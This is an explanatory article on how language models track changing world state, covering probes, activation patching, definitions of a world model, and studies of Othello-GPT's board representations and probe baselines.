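# How language models represent and track the state of a world

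## What does it mean for a language model to track the state of a world?

State tracking is the task of working out how things stand now from a record of what has happened. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it faces this task whenever a text describes changes without restating their result. Here is a short example:

> The key is in Box A, the coin is in Box B and the stamp is in Box C. Put the ring into Box B. Move the key from Box A to Box B. Move the coin from Box B to Box C. Box B contains the

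The right completion names the ring and the key. No sentence mentions those two objects together, and a reader who copies the opening description will answer "coin", which is no longer there, so finishing the last sentence correctly requires following the moves. The story imitates a test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* by Kim and Schuster (2023), who regard keeping up with such changes as a prerequisite for understanding discourse. The choice of question matters because, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out, a box that no operation touches requires no tracking. Copying its first description gives the right answer.

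The world state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, here the contents of all three boxes. Each event changes the state, and Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this update as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where the new state sₜ depends on the previous state sₜ₋₁ and the latest event xₜ. Applying f three times leads from the state at the start of the story to the state at its end. A chess record has the same structure, with the board as state and moves as events, and so does a program whose lines change the values of variables. Mozer and colleagues distinguish this kind of updating from lookup, where a network retrieves something the text has already stated.

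The model receives a string of tokens, not the state itself. Tokens are words, pieces of words or, in a game record, whole moves. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score, and training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows more probable. This objective doesn't explicitly require the network to track boxes, but the network might do so anyway because it would improve its predictions.

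### What a transformer can compute, and when

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers. Every position in the text has its own residual stream, which is the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums, computes a result, and adds it back. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Below, "activation" means the vector at one position after a given layer.

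Attention moves information between positions. An attention head picks out earlier tokens that matter for the current one and copies information from their residual streams into the current token's stream. Small networks called MLPs then process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

The network computes each layer for all positions in parallel, so layer 5 at the current position can use what earlier positions held after layer 4, but not their layer-5 results. Suppose a network updated the state event by event, using one layer for each. If layer 1 produces the state after the ring arrives, then the state after the key's move can appear in layer 2 at the earliest, and the state after the coin's move in layer 3. Mozer and colleagues conclude that, in general, each new state must lie deeper in the stack than the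 one before, so a long enough sequence uses up the layers.

They also describe how a model can avoid computing every intermediate state. For some kinds of update, the result of a whole sequence of events can be computed with one simpler function of the starting state and the inputs. In the boxes example, an object's location depends only on the last sentence that moved it, so a network could find that sentence and skip the states in between. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained models do seem to collect the relevant facts when they reach the question instead of updating as they read.

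### Four explanations of a correct answer

Researchers disagree sharply about what language models do in general when they answer correctly. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts Ilya Sutskever's view that such networks learn a compressed and usable representation of the world with that of critics who credit "approximate retrieval" from a vast memorised store. At least four explanations for a correct completion of the story are worth separating, because they imply different behaviour on inputs the model has never seen.

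The network may have memorised the sequence. The extreme case of memorisation is "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that mimics intelligence with an enormous table of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Blockhead to illustrate what sceptics believe. A table fails on every sequence it lacks, so researchers can test for memorisation by withholding a block of sequences from training and then testing the network on them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with a model trained on the board game Othello.

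Surface statistics, which are correlations among tokens that do not reflect the process behind the text, are harder to rule out because they carry over to new sentences with familiar vocabulary. Examples include which words tend to appear near "key" and which objects tend to be found in boxes. But word counts ignore order. A key that starts in A can be moved from A to B and then from B to A. A key that starts in B can go through the same two moves in the opposite order. The words describing the moves are the same, but the first key ends in A and the second in B. A network that relied on word counts would treat both sequences of moves alike.

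A heuristic is a local rule that is often right. For the story above, the rule "answer with whatever most recently went into the box" produces "key", which is a good next word. The rule also works for new objects and new boxes, but it fails when the next sentence takes the key out again. A network with thousands of such rules can cover most ordinary cases, but Quanta Magazine describes this approach as lacking robustness, meaning that a small change in conditions can lower performance. If a network relies on such rules, its errors should cluster in the cases they don't handle.

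Finally, the network may have learned a general procedure that computes f, or something equivalent, on any sequence. If so, it should answer correctly for unfamiliar combinations and orders, up to whatever length its layers allow. Its failures should depend on how much updating a story requires and hardly at all on which objects are in it. In practice, a general procedure can be hard to distinguish from a collection of rules, because an imperfectly learned procedure also makes mistakes and a large enough collection of rules will look general on any finite test.

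One network can do several of these things at once. It might memorize a game's common openings, apply rules of thumb in the middle of the game, and properly compute the state of some squares on the board. So it may track the state for some inputs but not others, or track only part of the state.

It also fails to distinguish three claims: that the activations represent the state, that the network uses this representation to produce its output, and that it computes the state correctly. A network could hold the contents of every box in its activations but answer using the last-object rule. It could also use those contents and answer wrongly because it had updated them incorrectly after a move. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, report a real example of the second case. They examined a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan, whose illegal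 turns earlier researchers had taken as evidence of an incoherent map. The internal map was highly faithful, and the model used it, but it made illegal turns because it mislocated its current position on the map. The output alone would not have revealed this, which is why much of the research on state tracking examines activations.

### Reading the state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the state from a network's activations. In the box example, they would run the model on thousands of stories, record the activation at the final token after some layer, and label each recording with the box that holds the key. They would then train the classifier on some of the recordings and test it on the rest, without changing the network.

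A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate step, typically by taking weighted sums, setting the negative ones to zero and taking weighted sums of the results. A transformer's own layers also read the residual stream through weighted sums, so the next layer could directly use information that a linear probe finds. A nonlinear probe can detect more, but it may compute part of the answer itself. If the activations held only a list of the moves, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could learn to work out the contents of the boxes from that list.

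*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with interpreting a probe's accuracy. An accuracy of 87.8%, Belinkov's example, means little without a comparison, since a probe can extract information even from a network with random weights. One control is to train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Selectivity tends to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones.

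Surface statistics can also make a probe succeed. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced a language model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Linear probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.42 and 0.59. Probes on Llama-2 did much better, at 0.88 to 0.91, but a good part of the apparent "map" and "timeline" was available without a network processing the input. The objection is weaker for a changing state. Unlike a city, the key moves, and Barenholtz's averages of word vectors discard the word order needed to tell where it went.

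The more basic limitation is that even an accurate probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be absent or may be in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.

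### Changing the state to see what happens

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation through an intervention, in which they change the representation during a run and observe the output. For example, if a probe decodes "the key is in Box B" from an activation, they can alter the activation until the probe decodes "the key is in Box A", then check whether the model becomes less likely to complete "Box B contains the" with "key". A change in the expected direction is evidence that the network uses the representation, which a probe alone can't provide.

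Activation patching takes the replacement values from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps. In the boxes example, we write a second story in which the key goes to Box C instead of Box B, run the model on it and save the activations. We then run the model on the original story, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and position, with its saved value from the second story. If "key" drops out of the likely completions, that activation carries information about where the key went. Repeating this across layers and positions shows how the difference between the two stories moves through the model.

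The direction of the patch affects the conclusion. Copying an activation from an altered run into a normal one tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and copying from a normal run into an altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. When an output needs two components together, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. When either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the output back, but damaging only one does not break it. Networks sometimes contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case where they compensated for about 70% of the loss after researchers disabled the main component. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

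A more worrying difficulty is that the edited activation may be one the network never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a patched activation r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. This is often harmless, because later layers are insensitive to the difference. But it can also activate a pathway that is dormant on real inputs and happens to give the expected answer, making a false hypothesis appear confirmed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers dispute how common this is. It also cites a result that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network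 to any algorithm, which is a good reason to keep the mapping between activations and states simple.

A single intervention therefore provides only limited evidence about a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, removing the mechanism destroys it, replacing the mechanism with a simpler one preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

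### A definition of "world model"

Researchers often summarise positive results by saying that a network has a world model, but the term has no universally accepted definition, according to *Beyond World Models* (2025). In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition based on probing, which concerns the network's internals rather than its accuracy. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly using a lookup table, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

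Call the world W, and let an observation function α turn it into input data X. The network computes f from X to outputs Y. Cut the network at some layer, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁, with f₁ leading from the input to the activations Z and f₂ from there to the output. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

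φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In the example, W is the boxes and what happens to them, α is the writing of the story, M is a table of which object is where, and g is a linear probe. The equation requires that reading the table off the activations give the same result as reading it off the boxes. Both functions must be simple. Otherwise almost anything would qualify, because a complicated enough g could construct the table by itself.

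Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads M directly from the input. This can be hard to satisfy because word statistics alone may reveal M, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the geography found in language models is learned. The model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers M from the output. This condition excludes networks trained to report the state, which would be expected to represent it.

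Neither condition shows that the network uses M. For that, M must also be "causal", meaning that it determines at least some varying aspect of the output. The standard example is a network trained on product reviews, in which researchers found one neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at one value produced negative text, and fixing it at another produced positive text, although the neuron did not determine the exact next character. A world model may also be "local", meaning that it holds only in some situations, and the three researchers speculate that local world models are the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

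Real networks seldom satisfy equations exactly, so the definition allows a good approximation, and what counts as good depends on the context. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a readout well above chance but far from perfect can be enough to show that a network does more than memorise superficial statistics. Allowing approximation also leaves room for networks that mix a world model with heuristics, which they suspect is common. An approximate fit is then evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour. The standard is deliberately fairly weak. It requires a network to represent the current state, but not to simulate what an action would do.

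### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, which concern something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so in their view adding more text does not help.

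Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps the cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but fails when the other speaker needs help building a weapon from sticks to fight off a bear, because it has never connected the word "stick" with anything. In a second thought experiment, which is closer to state tracking, a model is trained on Java code with no sample inputs or outputs and then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller consider this request plainly unfair, because the training data contained nothing about what execution does.

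They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but reply that a learner could benefit only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That seems too strong, because training a model to predict the next token of a test file already rewards it for working out the expected result, which is one of the tokens. Similarly, the box story's author kept the state consistent, so the text carries information about the state even though it never displays it.

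None of this refutes Bender and Koller's main thesis. The puzzle is unchanged if we replace "key" and "ring" with nonsense words, so a network could track every box without any link between its words and physical objects. The lack of such a link is also no reason to expect the network to fail at tracking the boxes. Millière (2026) traces the wider dispute to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition, which experiments on activations are unlikely to resolve. Whether a network represents a particular state and uses it is a narrower question. Board games are convenient for studying it because the moves completely determine the board, and the network can learn from the moves without ever seeing a board.

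## Can a board position be read from a model trained only on Othello moves?

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by "outflanking", which means placing a disc so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of one or more opposing discs has one of the player's own discs at each end. The player then flips the outflanked discs to their own colour. Players who cannot outflank anything forfeit their turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. Sixty squares are empty at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves.

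Flipping makes the board depend on the order of the moves. Discs never leave the board, so an unordered list of moves is enough to work out which squares are occupied. It isn't enough for the colours, because a disc can change colour many times after a player places it, and each change depends on the discs around it at that moment. Take two short games, with letters for rows and numbers for columns, that start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4:

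- Black C5, White E6, Black F3, White C4
- Black C5, White C4, Black F3, White E6

The two games differ only in the order of White's moves, but the first ends with a black disc on D4 and a white one on E5, and the second ends with the reverse. When White plays E6 early, E4 is still white, so White outflanks the black disc on E5 and flips it. When White plays E6 late, Black has already flipped E4, so E5 stays black. A single move can also flip many discs, some far from the square played.

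Othello has far too many positions and move sequences to store. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives figures of about 10²⁸ legal positions and about 10⁵⁸ nodes in the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves.

### Training on lists of moves

Li and colleagues chose Othello partly for that size, because they wanted a game simpler than chess that a network still couldn't memorise. They trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The weights started out random, and nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that there are two colours.

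Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves and another on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Neither version received any reward for winning. The synthetic games also contain no strategy to learn, because their moves are random. The best possible prediction for these games spreads the probability evenly over all the legal moves, so the training rewards the network for very little besides telling legal moves from illegal ones.

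The researchers then gave each model partial games not seen in training and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The model trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

This is a lenient test, since a model that is unsure about several squares can still pass by picking one safe move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the synthetic model assigns to illegal moves. Across 1,000 games, this total started low, grew as the games went on, and reached 7.1% at move 58. So the model's first choice is almost always legal, but sampling moves from its predictions would produce some illegal ones, mostly late in the game.

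The amount of data is a simpler explanation for the championship model's higher error rate than the theory that learning good moves distracts from learning legal ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained the same type of model, GPT-2, on different numbers of games. With 200,000 random games, it chose illegal moves 13.6% of the time, and with 2 million, 10.4%. With the full championship collection, which is smaller than either, the rate was 5.6%. They tested each model on the kind of games it was trained on, and expert games may well be easier to predict, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. But it gives no sign that a model learns the rules less well from expert games than from the same number of random ones.

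### Removing a quarter of the game tree

A low error rate on new games could still come from memorisation if the new games closely resembled the old ones. To test this, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree from training. The model trained on these games predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen, and the researchers concluded that memorised sequences could not explain its performance.

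Li and colleagues note in a footnote that removing C5 openings doesn't remove every board that follows from them, because different sequences can lead to the same position. For example, the moves C5, C6, D6 produce the same board as D6, C6, C5, and the second sequence could still appear in the training games. They explain that they only meant to prevent memorisation of the input, and that the network is given only moves, never boards.

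The reply seems right for memorisation, since a network could only benefit from having seen the same board elsewhere if it could recognise that two different sequences lead to it. The test is much weaker evidence against heuristics. A rule about a few neighbouring squares works equally well after any opening, so a network full of such rules would also pass. Li and colleagues therefore went on to examine the activations.

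### Probing for black and white

Each square had its own probe, which classified the square as black, white or empty from the model's activation at the latest move. The probes were trained on 80% of the recorded activations and tested on the rest.

Linear probes on the synthetic model misclassified between 20.4% and 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, only modestly better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes did far better. Their error was 11.3% after the first layer, fell steadily to 1.7% after the seventh, and rose to 4.6% after the last. On a board of 64 squares, the best linear probe therefore got about 13 wrong and the best nonlinear probe about 1. On the championship model, the best nonlinear probe misclassified about 9.4% of squares.

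Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". They supported this by editing the activations, which changed the predicted moves as expected. It would be odd, though, for a transformer to store its most useful information in a form its own layers can't easily read, because those layers take weighted sums of the activations.

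### Whose disc is it?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved the puzzle by changing the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they trained linear probes on the same synthetic model to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer listed to 99.6% near the end of the network, where the probe misclassifies about one square in every four boards.

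Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found nearly the same thing in an eight-layer model they trained themselves. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes. The two columns of results differ only in what the probes predict.

| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
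| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

This small change matters so much because a linear probe can only add, and translating "mine" into "black" or "white" requires multiplication, even though the translation is easy for anyone who knows whose turn it is.

To see this, consider a square that has a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let c be the colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m × p, as the four possible cases confirm:

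| Player to move (p) | Owner of the disc (m) | Colour (c = m × p) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | Black (+1) |

Now suppose that there were a weighted sum of m and p, with weights a and b and a constant k, that came out positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases would require

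a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

Adding these two inequalities gives 2k > 0, so k must be positive. The two white cases would require

−a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0.

Adding these gives 2k < 0, so k must be negative. It can't be both, so no such weights exist. This pattern is called "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of a distinction that can't be made with a weighted sum. Giving the probe a separate sum for each answer doesn't help, because its output is black rather than white when one weighted sum exceeds another, and the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

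This assumes that the activations contain m and p as separate quantities and do not contain their product in a linear form. The error rates suggest that this is roughly true. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" is correct for about 53% of squares. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore be wrong on about half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. Their linear probes had error rates of about 20.4% to 23.1%, and those of Hazineh and colleagues about 24% to 25%. The linear colour probes therefore seem to have detected which squares were occupied but almost nothing about the colours. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from new measurements on the released model. Its linear probe scored 74.5% for black and white and 98.6% for mine and yours. The placement of the discs explains the first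 score without any flips.

The derivation also explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded. Two intermediate units are enough to multiply m by p:

c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If m and p are equal, one of the two terms is 2 and the other is 0, so c is 1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and c is −1. The nonlinear probes could easily have learned this step, in which case the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues observed was in the probe and not in the model. There is another way round the problem that requires no nonlinearity. If researchers only probed positions in which Black is about to move, p would always be +1, colour and ownership would coincide, and a linear probe for colour should work.

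Mine/yours coding suits the model's task. The rule for legal moves is stated in terms of the player's own discs and the opponent's, so it is the same for both players, and Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves with the same weights. If its activations recorded colours instead, later layers would need one version of the rule for Black and another for White. Mine/yours coding does reverse every disc's label each time the turn passes, even if the disc is not flipped. This is not a problem for a transformer, which computes new activations at every position in the move sequence anyway.

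Nanda and colleagues see their result as adding to the earlier work, not refuting it, since both studies found a representation of the board. They draw a lesson about "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious labels for a person looking at a board, but the failure of a linear probe for one label is weak evidence about a closely related one. In their physics example, a network calculates gravitational forces, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who probed for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while someone who probed for squared distance, which Newton's law uses, would call it linear. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends partly on which quantity researchers choose to probe for.

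The failure of a linear probe is therefore weak evidence, and we don't know how many other failures would disappear with better labels. Researchers may also be tempted to keep trying labels until one works. That isn't a serious worry here, because the rules of the game give an independent reason to expect the new labels to work, and adding the probe's directions to the activations changes the model's moves accordingly.

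### Smaller models and other architectures

Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, which is small for a language model but large for a board game, so Hazineh and colleagues trained models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the larger models, getting roughly nine squares in ten right.

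That is impressive for a single layer, but a network could get many squares right without tracking flips. On average, about half of the squares are empty, and the move list shows which ones. A disc also stays with the player who placed it until someone flips it, so a network that only recorded who played where would get many of the remaining squares right. Flips are harder to track, and the gradual rise from 91% to over 99% in the deeper models presumably reflects them. Hazineh and colleagues also found that editing the board representation in the one-layer model did not have the expected effect on its moves, although it did in a model with four layers and one head.

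Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest have 7 billion weights, far more than Othello-GPT, and some of the seven, unlike Othello-GPT, have one part that reads the input and another that produces the output. The researchers trained each model both from scratch and after ordinary training on text. When they used all of the synthetic games, every version chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, so legal play is evidently not limited to one small network.

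Most of the improvement came with the first 2 million random games. Mistral, when trained from scratch, went from 48.2% illegal moves with 2,000 games to 8.3% with 2 million. But no model got below 7.6% until it was trained on the full collection, about ten times larger. Prior training on text did not reliably help. On the championship games, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6% to 13.6% but lowered Mistral's slightly. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two consecutive moves instead of one, the error rates with the full synthetic data rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

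Yuan and Søgaard also looked for evidence about representations that did not depend on probes. They took two models' final-layer activations for the same games and looked for a linear mapping from one set to the other. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. In some examples, the token most similar to a predicted move was a neighbouring square on the board, although the models had seen the squares only as arbitrary symbols. They consider these results stronger support for a world model than the probing studies provide.

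The similarity scores are weak evidence that the models represent the board. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games such models chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so what they had in common was not a reliable grasp of the position. Two networks that process the same games could also have similar activations because both record the move number or the latest move. Yuan and Søgaard did not check individual squares, so their results provide less evidence about the board than a square-by-square probe does, though they extend the finding about legal play to many more models.

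### Several sets of rules in one model

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses invented variants of Othello to investigate whether the way a network represents the board is specific to Othello or has to do with tracking a board in general. In NoMidFlip, a player flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked row. In DelFlank, outflanked discs disappear instead of flipping, a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and the starting position is different. A third variant, Iago, has the same rules as ordinary Othello but shuffled tokens, so the symbol for one square stands for another.

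They trained models of the same size as Othello-GPT on 20 million games of a single variant, or on 40 million games from two variants. To compare performance across games with different numbers of legal moves, they used the score

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U).

Here P is the ideal prediction, Q is the model's prediction, U gives every move the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses uniformly scores 0. Every model scored above 0.98 on every game in its training data. Linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty worked for each variant, including DelFlank, in which a square can become empty again.

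In the models that had learned two games, the probes for one game resembled those for the other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, was around 0.95 between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip and around 0.67 between ordinary Othello and DelFlank. Despite the lower similarity, Chawla and colleagues could edit DelFlank boards almost as effectively with the ordinary Othello probes as with DelFlank's own.

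The shuffled game gave the clearest result. The probes for Othello and Iago had a similarity of about 0.03, as expected for unrelated vectors, but rotating one set raised it to 0.98. Rotation can make even random probes look somewhat alike, so the baseline is 0.68, the similarity for shuffled probes after the same procedure. Chawla and colleagues then ran the model on an Othello game, rotated its activations partway through the run, and compared its output with the legal moves in Iago. The predictions were almost perfect when they did this at any layer but the last, and the same rotation worked for all of these layers. The names of the squares evidently affect where the board is represented in the activations, but not how the parts of that representation relate to each other.

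The same list of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. When a model is trained on both Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, the moves don't determine which game is being played until one of them is legal in only one game. Before then, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the legal moves in both. Chawla and colleagues found that the model used largely the same directions to represent the two boards, and that these directions differed most for squares where the boards were likely to differ. A few components in the fourth and fifth layers computed which game was more likely, and adjusting them shifted the model's predictions towards either game. Before the adjustment, moves legal only in Othello received 48% of the probability on moves legal in just one game. Adjusting the components towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and adjusting them towards NoMidFlip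 lowered it to 1%.

The model behaved differently with DelFlank. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in ordinary Othello beyond about 12 moves, so a longer sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from Othello. On such sequences, probes in the fifth layer recovered the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, even though the sequence determines both boards equally well. The model accurately represented only the board that was useful for prediction, which is a good reason to expect world models in trained networks to be only as complete as the training data requires.

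### Squares and owners as separate parts

A set of linear probes for Othello has 192 directions, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with the three labels. The list does not show that "C3 is mine" and "C3 is yours" concern the same square, or that C3 is next to C4. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* whether the 192 directions are built from a smaller number of shared parts.

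Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is then

rₛᵀ B f꜀,

so B acts as a record of which label goes with which square, and the two vectors look up one entry. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the probe classified about 99% of squares correctly. It needed 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. One might suspect that the linear probes simply contain a lot of redundancy that any compression would remove. But when Lee and colleagues compressed them to about the same size with a standard method that ignores the distinction between squares and labels, accuracy fell to 85%.

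Two numbers per label are also the minimum for high accuracy. One mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones. The other, which is the m of the derivation above, separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

The vectors for the squares partly reproduce the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its actual neighbours. The distance between two squares in rows and columns also explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Some of that could come from the probe or from regularities in Othello positions, so they trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations that encoded real boards with random vectors, and distance then explained 24%. The difference must come from Othello-GPT, which had to infer from the moves alone which squares are close together.

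Lee and colleagues have shown that the network's directions can be factored into parts for squares and parts for owners, but their method requires researchers to know beforehand which parts to look for. They do not claim that the network itself stores squares and owners separately and then combines them.

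## When does a successful probe show that the model represents and uses the state?

A linear probe can read the Othello board from the model's activations with over 99% accuracy, but this may not show that the model represents the board. The activations might hold little more than a record of the moves, from which the probe itself works out the board. Or most of the board might be easy to predict from the moves, so that the probe could score highly even if the network computed very little. Even if the network does represent the board, it may not use the representation.

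### Untrained networks and lucky guesses

The usual control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and Li and colleagues did this for both of their probes. On the untrained network, the linear probe misclassified at least 26.7% of squares and the nonlinear probe at least 25.4%. The nonlinear probe therefore beat the linear one by little more than one percentage point, compared with almost 19 points on the trained network. If it could compute the flips from any record of the moves, it should have done so on both networks. This is good evidence that the probe isn't computing the flips itself, but it isn't conclusive, because a random network makes the moves harder to decode and a trained one might record them more clearly.

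Another baseline is guessing. Always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time, and Nanda and colleagues raised this to 61.8% by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. They also report that a linear probe on an untrained network scores only about 35%, far below the 73% that Li and colleagues found. Because 35% is worse than always answering "empty", the probe evidently failed to learn even that answer, and comparing the trained network with it makes the trained network look better than it should.

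### Floors and headroom

None of these baselines takes account of who played where, which is written in the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing a probe with classifiers that receive a simple description of the input and nothing else. For Othello, the description records which player placed each disc but never simulates a flip, so it amounts to the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. The accuracy of these classifiers is the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the full input, which is 100% here because the moves determine the board. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

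U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For mine/yours labels, the floor is 0.81 and a linear probe scores 0.986, so

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93.

Garg gives 92%, presumably from unrounded figures. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information about flips that the simple description lacks.

For black/white labels, ignoring every flip gives a floor of 0.80. The linear probe scores only about 0.74, which gives a normalised score of −0.30. The floor is also a tougher standard than an untrained network. The best linear probe that Li and colleagues trained was right for 79.6% of squares, about six points better than their untrained network but no better than ignoring the flips.

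A nonlinear black/white probe recovers 45% of the headroom with Garg's classifiers. By the same formula, Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe, which is 98.3% accurate, would recover about 91%. The normalised score depends on the probe as well as the network, so a low score doesn't show that the information is missing from the network.

The same analysis casts much more doubt on some other results. Researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. Garg found that classifiers given only short word sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The probes' high accuracy is therefore very little evidence about the network, though a similar accuracy is strong evidence in the Othello case.

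How far a probe can beat its baseline can also differ between squares on one Othello board. No move can flip a disc in a corner, so it always belongs to the player who placed it, and even a perfect probe for the corners wouldn't show that the network tracks flips. It would make sense to report a baseline for each square.

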